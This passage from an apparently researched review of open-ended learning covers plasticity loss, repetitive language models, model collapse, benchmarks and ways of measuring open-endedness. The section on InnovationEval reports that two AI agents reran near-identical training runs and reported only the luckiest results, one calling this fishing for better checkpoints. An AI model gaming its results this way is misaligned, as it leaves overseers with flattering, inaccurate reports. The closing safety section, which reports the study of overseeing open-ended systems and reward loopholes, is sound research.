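Tierra, Thomas Ray's population of self-copying programs, eventually began to loop or stopped evolving. Mark Bedau and Norman Packard devised statistics for classifying evolving systems, and in 1997 Bedau and others applied them to Evita, a similar program. They concluded that systems like Tierra lack the signs of open-ended evolution seen in nature. Evita lacked Tierra's parasites, so this result is weaker evidence about Tierra itself. But Russell Standish later measured the complexity of Tierra's own programs and found no growth. One likely reason is that Tierra's programs could do little except copy themselves and exploit one another's copying.

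AdA, the agent that learned unfamiliar XLand tasks within minutes, had a far richer world, with 25 billion tasks. But Hughes and colleagues say that novelty started to plateau after about a month of training. They call AdA finitely open-ended because it stays open-ended only over that period, not indefinitely. AdA and its teacher trained for only about five weeks in total, so there was little time to see whether anything new would follow the plateau.

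Hughes and colleagues attribute AdA's leveling off to both the limited range of tasks and the size of the agent's network. The AdA team's comparisons fit both explanations, since a larger pool of tasks improved performance, with a bigger gain for a larger network. The comparisons don't show which limit the agent reached first.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

An agent that can no longer learn does not benefit from a richer world. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, showed that ordinary neural networks reach this state if they train for long enough. Loss of plasticity is different from forgetting, which makes a network worse at old tasks but may leave it able to learn new ones quickly. A network that has lost plasticity learns new tasks badly, even if it remembers all the old ones.

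The main experiment used ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. Dohare and colleagues paired its 1,000 classes to make up to half a million small tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, they trained the network on 1,200 pictures and tested it on 200 others. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so falling scores would mean that the network was getting worse at learning. On early tasks, networks classified up to 88 per cent of the test pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which can draw only a straight boundary between two classes. Changing the settings affected when the decline began but seldom prevented it.

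A second experiment separated loss of plasticity from forgetting by training the network on old classes of picture as well as new ones. The network learned to recognise five classes, then ten, and so on up to 100. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures, because its earlier learning helped. After 40 classes it began to lose plasticity, and with all 100 it was 5 per cent less accurate than the network trained from scratch.

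The third experiment matters most for open-ended learning because it used reinforcement learning. A simulated robot shaped like an ant had to walk forward. The floor's friction stayed constant, so nothing in the robot's environment changed. With a standard algorithm, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps the robot was failing every attempt. Most of the network's units had become dormant, meaning they were hardly ever active.

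Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps recycling the units that contribute least:

1. The network trains as usual.
2. After each update, the program revises its estimate of how useful each unit is: new usefulness = 0.99 × old usefulness + 0.01 × size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights.
3. From time to time, it takes the least useful unit in a layer and gives it new random incoming weights.
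4. It sets that unit's outgoing weights to zero, so the change doesn't disturb what the network already does.
5. It leaves the new unit alone for a fixed number of updates. Without this protection, the unit would be the next to go, since its usefulness starts at zero.

In the test with 100 kinds of picture, replacing only one unit in a layer of 512 about every 200 updates eliminated the loss of plasticity. The method, combined with a small penalty on large weights, also kept the ant improving throughout a run of 50 million steps.

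Dohare and colleagues conclude that sustained learning needs a random component as well as gradient descent. Their ImageNet results support this less clearly than their results with the ant robot. On ImageNet, the penalty on large weights was enough by itself to keep the network improving for at least 5,000 tasks. With the ant, the penalty alone made the weights too small for the robot to settle into good behaviour.

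These networks were small by present standards. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) tests for the same problem in language models with between 5 million and 314 million parameters (adjustable weights, excluding those that represent the vocabulary). Each model was trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then the sequence was repeated. After every cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which the main training never included, and measured how quickly the copy's errors fell.

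Models of every size eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese. The smallest declined from the first cycle onwards, while the one with 83 million parameters declined only after the seventh. The researchers fitted a formula to the point at which the decline began:

blocks of training before the decline = 0.000013 × (number of parameters)^0.827,

where a block is 5 billion tokens of one language. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8, not 2. The formula predicts that a model with 1 billion parameters would begin to decline after 1.8 trillion tokens and one with 7 billion after about 9 trillion. Both figures lie well beyond the sizes tested, although an earlier study by Springer and others had found that models with 1 billion parameters became harder to adapt after more than 2 trillion tokens.

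Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues describe the effect as relatively small. They also found it in the three models trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause. Dormant units became more common in some models but not in the one that declined most, and no other internal measurement fully explained the loss. They did not test whether continual backpropagation would prevent the loss.

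### Language models that repeat themselves

Voyager and the Darwin Gödel Machine avoid the loss of plasticity because they never change the language model's weights. But every new task or program then comes from the same model, so the search will level off if the model keeps generating the same ideas.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested how varied such ideas are. The researchers gave each model 100 requests that have many good answers and collected 50 responses to each. They used another model to turn each response into a list of numbers, then compared the lists to measure similarity in meaning, where 1 means identical. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's 50 responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82, so combining several models may add less variety than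 one would expect. Two versions of the model Qwen produced the same nine-word motto for a social media page about success.

The similarity scores make the problem look worse than it is. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that two answers to the same question share a subject, length and style even when their ideas differ, as when one compares time to a river and the other compares it to a thief. Pairs with different ideas typically scored about 0.7, and 20 to 32 per cent scored above 0.8. Pairs of ordinary responses scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after this correction. It is unknown whether people's answers would be more varied, because neither team had a usable set of human answers.

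Schaeffer and colleagues also counted the ideas themselves. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the 750 responses compared time to a river. The rest included many rarer comparisons, such as a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle, so the models could produce alternatives. Telling a model to write as a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one measure of variety. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that rise could have been due to chance. An open-ended search needs new ideas more than new wording, so the result is less encouraging than the first measure suggests.

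Repetition can get worse once a search feeds a model its own earlier work. *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026) describes two such systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, which show a fixed model its previous programs and ask for better ones. In a test with a small model, both did worse than asking the model afresh each time, because misleading ideas kept reappearing in its prompts. *An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (2026) reports searches that stay with one principle and vary only its details. In its tests, several ways of broadening the search from the start occasionally produced large gains but did not reliably prevent this narrowing.

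The fault is easy to miss because the words can keep changing while the meaning narrows, as happened when groups of language models held long open discussions in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026). An archive might therefore keep filling with items that look new but add almost nothing.

### Training on a model's own output

A model that tends to repeat itself can permanently lose its rarer ideas when it is trained on its own output. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's responses compare time to a glacier, and developers train its successor on 100 of those responses, chosen at random. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of the 100 contains the comparison. The successor would then have no example to learn from, and a third model trained only on the successor's responses would be even less likely to recover the idea. Researchers call this model collapse, though they disagree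 about what the term covers.

When models train on generated data, the outcome depends on what else they train on. *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* (2026) distinguishes replacing old data with generated data from adding generated data to it. Keeping the original text preserves the rare examples, although they may make up a shrinking share of the total. Different models can also preserve different information. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) describes small models trained on generated text for up to 20 rounds. The number of different models that gave the best result increased with the number of rounds.

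A reliable check on each answer prevents some of the damage, as with the proofs that AlphaProof generated for its own training. R-Zero had no such check, and its answers became less accurate as its questions grew harder. But checking for correctness doesn't ensure variety. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026), one model wrote problems for another to solve. Almost all of the loss of variety came between the first and second rounds, after which the model kept writing similar problems. Randomly blocking part of its vocabulary made the problems from the whole run about 35 per cent more varied. Like continual backpropagation, this method restores randomness that ordinary training removes.

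### Does experience make an agent better at new tasks?

A long-running system collects notes, programs and examples. If these help only with tasks it has already seen, the collection can keep growing without the system getting better at new tasks. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested for this with puzzles from ARC-AGI, a benchmark in which each task has a hidden rule for turning one coloured grid into another.

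The agent receives a stream of 200 puzzles based on 25 rules, with about four rules in use at a time. Each rule appears in bursts of roughly three puzzles, with gaps of about thirty puzzles, until it has appeared eight times. The grid is new every time, so the agent would have to store the rule rather than the answer to solve a later puzzle at once. For each puzzle, the agent can request up to eight worked examples, losing one point for each. It also loses a point for every wrong answer, and the eighth wrong answer ends the attempt. If it fails a puzzle, it loses the full 16 points.

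After the stream, Lenton and colleagues stop the agent from learning and give it two tests. One contains 100 new puzzles based on the 25 familiar rules, and the other contains 100 puzzles based on rules that it has never met. They compare its costs with those of an identical agent whose memory they wiped before every puzzle:

saving = (cost without memory − cost with memory) ÷ cost without memory.

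If the agent without memory spends 10 points per puzzle and the one with memory spends 7, the saving is 30 per cent.

Most of the agents used one of two fairly small language models, Qwen3.5-9B or the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash. They worked inside a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and stores its notes. The first two rows of the table are simpler systems without a harness, included for comparison.

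| What the system kept | Model solving the puzzles | Saving on familiar rules | Saving on unseen rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples it had bought | Qwen | 37% | −1% |
| A program for each rule, stored automatically | Qwen | 65% | 3% |
| Whatever notes it chose to write | Qwen | −1% | −1% |
| Notes and programs by GLM, with expert instructions for both models | Qwen | 34% | None measurable |
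| Notes and programs, with expert instructions | GLM | 74% | 7% |
| Changes to its weights, learned by imitating GLM | Qwen | 57% | 29% |

On unseen rules, only weight training produced a saving clearly above zero. The notes and programs could in principle have helped, because all the rules were built from the same small operations on grids. An agent that stored those operations would have had a head start on any new rule.

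Left to themselves, the agents were also poor at keeping what they needed. GLM wrote down a rule for every task, but the harness displayed only six notes at a time and selected them without information about the next task. GLM was therefore shown the right rule only 40 of the 154 times a task returned. A third model, GPT-6 Luna, made no measurable saving in any of three harnesses without prompting. When the researchers asked it to store anything that might help later, it saved 42 per cent on familiar rules in one harness but nothing measurable in the other two. With detailed instructions on what to store, it saved 62 to 72 per cent on familiar rules in all three, but still nothing measurable on unseen rules.

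For the weight training, Qwen played the puzzles and GLM generated its own response to each situation Qwen reached. Qwen learned to imitate those responses. It then solved 47 to 52 of the 100 unseen puzzles, up from 18. Some of this gain came from learning to operate the harness, since the untrained Qwen solved 31 puzzles without one. But that cannot explain the whole gain, because the trained Qwen solved well over 31.

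The experiment is good evidence that weights can carry general skill that notes do not, at least for small models. The same stronger model taught Qwen in both cases, but its written notes produced no such gain. The experiment is much weaker evidence that an agent can keep improving alone, because the skill came from a teacher. Attempts to train Qwen without a teacher, through trial and error or from its own responses, failed. Lenton and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly used small models on the easiest version of the puzzles, and stronger models might write more useful notes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that AI systems also struggled to learn from repeated attempts at a complex board game.

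### Can agents invent a new training method?

A research system needs a supply of new methods as well as a way to learn from them. Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether agents can make a discovery comparable to one that people made. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first results. Two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a technique for the later stage of a language model's training. The standard for comparison was SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), a recent human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

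On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training and achieved only 15 per cent over the same amount of time. The method appeared to draw on techniques that Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the luckiest results. In its working notes, Fable 5 described doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

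These results are disappointing, but the standard was high. Epoch chose a successful paper for the comparison, which leaves out the researchers who looked for a better method and didn't find one. The comparison also covers only one invention. But having the idea was not the only obstacle, because two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and still failed to match its result.

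Agents have done better where they could test ideas quickly. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train a model out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception. Each trial took about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours, and starting the agents with human ideas didn't help. However, the agents could search the literature and had fixed benchmarks to guide them.

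Evidence from inside an AI company gives less reason to expect an early plateau. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR studied how AI affected research at Anthropic. METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because of AI, and found no strong sign of diminishing returns, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. The estimate also applies to AI used inside a company full of researchers, not to a system running on its own.

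### Do the limits keep moving?

Supporters of open-ended learning can reply that each of these limits moved when someone enlarged the part holding the system back. A bigger pool of tasks improved AdA. Larger language models kept their plasticity for longer, and continual backpropagation preserved it in smaller networks for as long as anyone tested. Blocking some of a model's vocabulary made its problems more varied. On this view, a plateau suggests that something needs enlarging and doesn't mean the whole approach must fail.

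No experiment has found a final limit, but it was usually people who noticed that a system had stalled, worked out why, and enlarged it. A system that needs such help at every plateau is open-ended only in combination with its engineers. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives a small example of automating part of this work. It used a model that interprets images to set a new target for each round of a simulation of simple life forms, based on images of the simulation. Novelty rose by only 0.009 on the measure used, and the model setting the targets was itself fixed.

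Enlarging one part of a system can also bring diminishing returns. In *Continual-ARC*, training Qwen on the puzzles of two users instead of one raised its saving on unseen rules from 29 to 40 per cent. With four users the saving was 39 per cent, although the number of rules had doubled again. Something other than the variety of tasks was then limiting the saving, perhaps the teacher or the size of the model.

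How much a plateau matters depends on the goal of open-ended learning. A process that must never stop would need some way to enlarge its own world, learner and source of ideas. If the goal is general intelligence, the process only has to last long enough to reach it. Nobody knows how long that is, so we can't tell from AdA's month-long run whether open-ended learning can get that far. A more informative experiment would run a system well past its plateau and then enlarge one part at a time, to find out which change starts it producing new things again and how long the effect lasts.

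## How can progress be measured without a fixed test?

Enlarging a stalled system is informative only if we can tell whether it has started producing new things again. A fixed benchmark is a poor guide because it measures only what its designers foresaw. For example, the designers of the island where AI agents played could not have written a test for the jumping throw, because they did not know it was possible. A plain count of new things is also a poor guide, because it includes random novelty. The television of random images that traps curious agents keeps showing pictures nobody has seen before, so it would outscore any learning system on such a count.

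### Counting what survives

Researchers in artificial life look for novelty that lasts. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, divide a system into components, such as genotypes (the different sets of genes in a population). They give each component a counter that goes up by one for every time step in which it exists, and then calculate three statistics:

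- diversity = the number of components that exist now
- mean activity = the sum of their counters ÷ diversity
- new activity = the sum of the counters that have only just become high enough to suggest a useful innovation ÷ diversity

If three genotypes have existed for 100, 40 and 10 steps, diversity is 3 and mean activity is 50.

A useless genotype can also last for a while by luck. To find out how long, Bedau and colleagues run a "shadow" population with the same number and timing of births and deaths as the real one, but with parents chosen at random. Adaptation gives a genotype no advantage there, so the shadow shows how high the counters rise by chance.

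Bedau and colleagues place a system in the most open-ended of their three classes if useful innovations keep arriving and its diversity grows without limit. The fossil record met this standard when they counted families of organisms as components, but Echo, a model by John Holland in which simulated agents fight, trade and mate, did not. The comparison was slightly uneven because fossils have no shadow population, so they assumed that any family that left fossils was well adapted.

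Dull systems can score well on these statistics. Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues (2019) point out in *The MODES Toolbox* that a single component that never changes will raise mean activity forever, because it gains a point at every step while its shadow counterpart soon dies out. Later versions of the classification accept unlimited growth in activity per component as a sign of open-endedness, so a population that only preserved old genotypes could seem open-ended. Using the median instead of the mean helps, but only while fewer than half the components are unchanging. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley (1999) built a series of toy models that eventually achieved unbounded activity, but called their success "underwhelming" and concluded that open-ended evolution must involve something more.

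The result also depends on what researchers count as a component. The same system can fall into one class when they track genes and another when they track bodies or behaviour. In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, De Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) chose genes as the components of the Tree of Life Simulation and found that its total activity could grow without limit.

### Four measures instead of one verdict

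Dolson and colleagues think it is more useful to measure degrees of open-endedness than to classify systems as open-ended or not. Their toolbox, MODES (Measurements of Open-ended Dynamics in Evolving Systems), starts with a filter that is easier to apply than a shadow population. Researchers wait a set number of generations and keep only the components that still have living descendants. They then calculate four quantities.

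| Measure | How researchers calculate it |
|---|---|
| Change | Count the kept components that were not in the previous kept set |
| Novelty | Count the kept components that were not in any earlier kept set |
| Complexity | Disable each part of a genome in turn, count the parts whose loss does harm, and take the highest count in the population |
| Ecology | Add up −p × log₂ p for all kept components, where p is each one's share of the total |

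A population that alternates between two forms shows change but no novelty. A component that never changes counts as new only once, so it can't keep raising the novelty score. The ecology measure increases with the number of types and with how evenly the population is spread among them. Four equally common types score 2 bits, but if one type makes up 97 per cent of the population and the others 1 per cent each, the score is 0.24 bits.

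Even so, a dull system could do well on all four measures. Imagine programs that leave more copies of themselves the more characters of an endless password they get right. Longer passwords would keep replacing shorter ones, so change and novelty would stay above zero and complexity would rise. If new groups with their own passwords kept appearing, ecology would rise too. Dolson and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the complexity measure. It disables one part of a genome at a time, so a robust genome, which may keep working without that part, can look less complex than a fragile one.

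### Counting problems that were new and solvable

POET's inventors wanted a measure for systems that generate tasks. In *Enhanced POET* they introduced ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. An environment adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

1. When the system creates it, it is neither too easy nor too hard, judged against every agent from the run so far.
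2. Some agent in the system eventually solves it.

The first condition excludes tasks that existing agents can already do, and the second excludes tasks that no agent can do. A terrain of random spikes that no walker could cross would therefore add nothing.

The original POET runs left open whether a longer run would have produced anything new, and the count helps to answer that. When the researchers ran the original system for 60,000 iterations, its count stopped rising after about 20,000. The enhanced version generates its terrain with a small neural network, so it isn't limited to stumps, gaps and steps. Its count kept rising almost in a straight line, though a little more slowly after 30,000 iterations. The researchers attribute the slowdown to harder terrain, which takes walkers longer to master.

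Enhanced POET also tests whether two terrains differ. It ranks all the walkers by their scores on each terrain and compares the rankings. A walker that keeps one leg raised might come last on flat ground and first among high stumps, so the two terrains count as different. If the walkers rank in the same order on two terrains, the terrains count as alike, even if they look nothing like each other. This method works in any domain where agents get scores, but on the original obstacles it took 82 per cent more computation than a hand-designed measure to reach the same variety.

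*Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022) describes ANNECS as reflecting the amount of interesting new content, which overstates what it measures. A ridge slightly higher than the last one adds one to the count if the walkers need a little more practice to cross it, and so does the first appearance of a completely new kind of obstacle. A steadily rising count therefore shows that the system keeps finding solvable problems, but those problems may all be similar.

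### Leaving the judgement to an observer

No one has found a formula that defines interesting novelty for every system, so some researchers leave that judgement to an observer. Sigaud and colleagues call a process open-ended for an observer if, at any time, it will still produce something the observer considers new. Such a process must therefore produce infinitely many different things.

They admit that trivial processes meet this condition. An agent could set itself the goal of counting to 1, then to 2, then to 3, and so on. A robot with a top speed of 10 metres per second could aim for 9, then 9.9, then 9.99. To rule these out, they suggest choosing a more demanding observer, or requiring new kinds of goal as well as new goals of the same kind. They also say their definition does not require the agent to get better at anything.

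Hughes and colleagues specify more precisely what the observer does. The observer studies a system's artifacts in order and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended to that observer if it meets two conditions:

- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a later artifact T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
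- **Learnability:** for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

An observer who stops studying will always find something harder to predict further ahead, but continued study improves predictions of whatever comes next. The invented prediction errors below meet both conditions.

| Artifacts studied | Error on artifact 40 | Error on artifact 50 | Error on artifact 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
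| First 20 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| First 30 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Errors rise from left to right (novelty) and fall from top to bottom (learnability). Counting fails the novelty test because an observer who has worked out the rule can predict every later number.

The noisy television fails too, because it stops producing novelty once the observer has learned how often each brightness appears. From then on, every picture is exactly as hard to predict as the last. If someone kept switching to unrelated channels at random, novelty would return, but the sequence would not be learnable because watching the old channels would not help the observer predict the next one.

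AlphaGo counts as open-ended when the observers are expert human players. The artifacts are the successive versions of its policy during training. It plays winning moves that professionals would rarely consider, and people who study its games play better against it, but it then finds new ways to beat them.

A model trained on fixed data stops offering an observer anything new once the observer has learned everything in the data, but a person may run out of memory before then. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading ever harder Wikipedia articles. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with an article on the chain rule, however many articles they have already read. The sequence is then no longer learnable for that reader, even though it still contains new material.

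### Whose surprise counts?

The same system can therefore be open-ended to one observer and not to another. AlphaGo would never surprise an observer who already knew the best possible strategy for Go. It would surprise an average player, but that player would eventually find its play too unusual to learn from. For AI research, Hughes and colleagues give priority to human observers because people want discoveries they can understand and use. Human observers also matter for safety, because people can't properly oversee a system whose output they no longer understand.

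The definition becomes objective once researchers choose a fixed observer. They have to choose what counts as an error before looking at the system, because otherwise an observer could ignore the artifacts and invent a more interesting sequence. It is an open question whether all reasonable observers would eventually agree about a system.

A system is infinitely open-ended to an observer if it keeps meeting both conditions however long the observer watches, and finitely open-ended if it meets them up to some time limit, as AdA did for about a month. The strict version of learnability is hard to meet in practice, since a single artifact that confuses the observer would violate it. Hughes and colleagues suggest a looser version that allows a small chance that more study makes predictions worse.

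### Does new and learnable mean better?

Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* that a system can meet both conditions without becoming more capable. An agent might invent ever more elaborate dances, each surprising at first but easier to follow for an observer who has studied the earlier ones, and learn nothing that helps it do anything else. They propose measuring how much useful information an agent has acquired, with reward determining what is useful.

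They work with bandits, a simple kind of problem named after slot machines. At each step the agent chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on the action, on hidden facts about the environment and on chance. The action doesn't change what happens later. For an average reward ρ, they define the bit-equivalent as

B(ρ) = the smallest possible I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing an action A that earn at least ρ on average.

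Here θ is the set of hidden facts, and I(θ; A) is how much information the choice of action A carries about them. Suppose one of eight buttons gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. An agent with no information about which button is rewarded gets 1/8 on average, so the bit-equivalent of 1/8 is zero. To get 1 every time, the agent needs three bits of information to identify the right button.

Zhu and Van Roy call an environment open-ended if some agent can make its average bit-equivalent grow at least in proportion to time. This is impossible when the agent has a finite set of actions. Picking one button out of 1,000 never requires more than log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so the bit-equivalent can't exceed that even if the agent plays forever. The agent may learn far more, such as the exact payout of every button to many decimal places, but the extra detail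 doesn't help it choose.

Infinitely many buttons are not enough either. If their average payouts are drawn independently from the same distribution, an agent that has pressed T times has tried at most T buttons, and its average bit-equivalent cannot exceed log T. This limit is 6.9 nats after 1,000 presses and only 13.8 after a million.

Their "insatiable" bandit does qualify. It amounts to an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value. The values average −1, but about 16 per cent of them are positive. At each step the agent turns on any finite set of switches and receives the sum of their values, plus some noise. An agent that knows a switch's value turns it on only if the value is positive, which adds 0.083 to its reward on average. The bounds in Zhu and Van Roy's proofs then give these figures:

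| Switches the agent knows | Average reward | Information needed for that reward |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 2 to 5 nats |
| 120 | 10 | 20 to 52 nats |
| 1,200 | 100 | 200 to 525 nats |

Ten times the reward takes roughly ten times the information, and there are always more switches to learn about. The agent still needs a sensible way to explore, because turning on an unknown switch lowers the reward by 1 on average. In Thompson sampling, a standard method, the agent randomly guesses all the hidden values based on what it knows, then acts as if the guess were right. The method fails here because any guess makes infinitely many untested switches look worth turning on. Restricting the agent to the first 100 switches avoids this but caps the bit-equivalent at 69 nats. Zhu and Van Roy prove that the method works if the agent starts with a few switches and considers more as it learns. In their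 version, each stage is twice as long as the one before, and the number of switches the agent considers roughly doubles with each stage.

This answers their objection to the observer-based definitions, because the agent can't keep qualifying unless it keeps learning things that earn reward. But it doesn't guarantee variety, since an endless row of switches qualifies even though few people would find it interesting. The improvement can also be tiny. In a variant where the average reward can never exceed 1, the environment still qualifies, although going from 0.999 to 0.9999 makes almost no practical difference.

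The reward in the insatiable bandit never changes, so by this definition an agent with one fixed objective can be an open-ended learner. Silver and Sutton expect much the same in a rich enough world. However, Zhu and Van Roy have defined the bit-equivalent only for bandits, and most of the skills that interest researchers depend on actions with lasting effects. Zhu and Van Roy say that extending the definition to environments with such effects is an important next step.

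| Approach | Who or what judges | What must continue or grow | Can researchers compute it for a real system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity statistics | Survival, compared with chance | Useful innovations and diversity | Yes, with records of births and deaths |
| MODES | Survival for a set number of generations | Change, novelty, complexity and ecology, each by degree | Yes, if the artifacts have descendants |
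| ANNECS | The system's own agents | The number of new tasks created and solved | Yes, if the system makes tasks with a clear pass mark |
| Endless novelty | Any observer | The supply of things the observer finds new | Only for the part of the run that has happened |
| Novelty and learnability | An observer who learns to predict | Surprise ahead, and improvement with study | Roughly, for a chosen observer and period |
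| Bit-equivalent | Reward | Useful information, in proportion to time | Not yet, beyond simple bandits |

### Tests that people write afterwards

Researchers often train an agent first and then test it on tasks it could not have prepared for. Sigaud and colleagues describe a version that Cartoni and Baldassarre proposed in 2018. An agent spends a long first phase in an environment without goals or rewards from people. Researchers then test it on tasks that represent the range of what is possible there. They can compare agents that taught themselves different things because all of them take the same test. *Continual-ARC* added a control by comparing each agent with a copy that had no memory.

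Such a test measures what an agent has learned so far, not whether it will keep learning. Researchers could better estimate whether it will by testing saved copies of the agent from different stages of training, with a fresh set of tasks each time. The tasks would still be limited to what their writers thought of, so they might not include the island agents' jumping throw. Researchers could cover such discoveries by turning each system's inventions into tests for the others. If one agent can do most of what a second has invented, but the second can do little of what the first has invented, the first has probably learned more.

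### People and language models as observers

People can rate artifacts directly, or researchers can measure how well people predict what a system will do next. Human judgement has worked well in Picbreeder, but people tire, forget and have personal tastes. They also couldn't keep up with a system that produces thousands of artifacts a day.

Language models are much cheaper than human judges, and Hughes and colleagues suggest using them to judge both novelty and learnability, but don't report testing how closely such judgements match people's. Related evidence is mixed. In OMNI, using a language model to filter out boring tasks improved training, though these tasks were fairly easy to recognise. When models took the place of Picbreeder's users, they were worse than people at spotting promising images.

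Automatic measures of similarity are also unreliable, as the work on repetitive language models found. A system that used them to detect novelty could miss new ideas and mistake new wording for real variety.

A model that guides the search is a particularly poor choice for the final assessment. Hughes and colleagues call such a model a proxy observer because it is no longer outside the system. A search that keeps whatever the model rates as interesting will tend to collect the model's mistakes, and the same model will then rate the collection highly. OMNI and OMNI-EPIC both use a language model to guide the search, so an independent observer would have to decide whether their archives are really varied.

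A language model could also act as the learning observer in the formal definition. Researchers would show it the first 100 artifacts and measure how well it predicted the 200th, then show it 50 more and measure again. They would repeat this over several runs of the system to average out chance differences. They would have to use the same model each time, because a newer one might predict better for reasons unrelated to the artifacts it had been shown. They would also need to compare its predictions with people's before using it in their place.

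### What a finite run cannot establish

None of these methods can show that a system will keep going forever because, as Sigaud and colleagues note, one would have to wait forever to find out. They suggest plotting the number of new goals over time and extending the curve. The system is open-ended if the curve keeps rising, even slowly, but not if it approaches a ceiling.

Judging this by eye is risky, and Dolson and colleagues recommend finding the mathematical curve that best fits the data. But a short run may fit several curves equally well. For example, it may not distinguish a system that discovers ten skills a day forever from one that starts at the same rate but can never discover more than 10,000 in total.

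| Days | Skills found by the endless system | Skills found by the limited system |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 300 | 296 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 6,321 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

After a month, the difference is too small to notice in a noisy experiment. Enhanced POET is a real example of this problem. Its count was still rising after 60,000 iterations, but its inventors expect it to flatten eventually. They infer this from their knowledge of the world they built rather than from the curve, since a walker can physically cross only so many obstacle courses.

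A plateau doesn't prove that a system isn't open-ended, either. Sigaud and colleagues' definition sets no limit on the time between new things, so a system that had produced nothing new for a year could still qualify. Only an argument about how the system works can rule out open-endedness, such as Zhu and Van Roy's proof for finite choices of action, or the fact that a system can make only a limited number of distinct artifacts. A run can support the weaker claim of finite open-endedness, which has to specify how long the system kept going and who the observer was.

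## Can a system without a fixed objective be steered and overseen?

An open-ended system has to keep surprising its observers, which makes it hard to know beforehand whether its next artifact will be safe. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Adrien Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman describe this as a tension between creativity and control. They imagine two societies that want to develop a particular technology. In the first, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything they find. They make discoveries easily, but some of these, such as better weapons, might do great harm. In the second, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell one another, which could slow progress so much that the technology never appears. Nobody knows exactly how to get most of the first society's benefits with little of its risk, and the paper offers few confident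 recommendations.

### What safety methods lose without an objective

Much safety research starts with a designer who has a goal, a reward that represents the goal, and an agent that learns to earn the reward. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt repeatedly. The designer can compare this behaviour with the goal and close the loophole in the reward.

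In an open-ended search, the program's incentives match the designer's aim less closely than in training on a fixed task. A designer might want a beneficial general intelligence but reward agents only for surviving and reproducing, on the theory that intelligence will eventually result. A reward for novelty likewise doesn't measure usefulness or harm. If such a search produces something dangerous, there may be no obvious error to correct. The designer can only change the conditions and see what happens, which is why Ecoffet and colleagues compare the job to regulating an economy rather than designing a product.

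Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, add that a system that keeps changing is harder to test, and the causes of its behavior are harder to find.

| Safety method | What it assumes | What changes in an open-ended search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the reward | The reward describes the result people want | The incentives affect the result only indirectly |
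| Compare behaviour with the goal | Someone has stated the goal | Overseers have to judge each new kind of behaviour as it appears |
| Test before release | The system stays much as it was during the test | Later artifacts may be unlike anything in the test |
| Repeat a run with one change, to find a cause | Similar starts lead to similar results | A small change can send the whole run in another direction |

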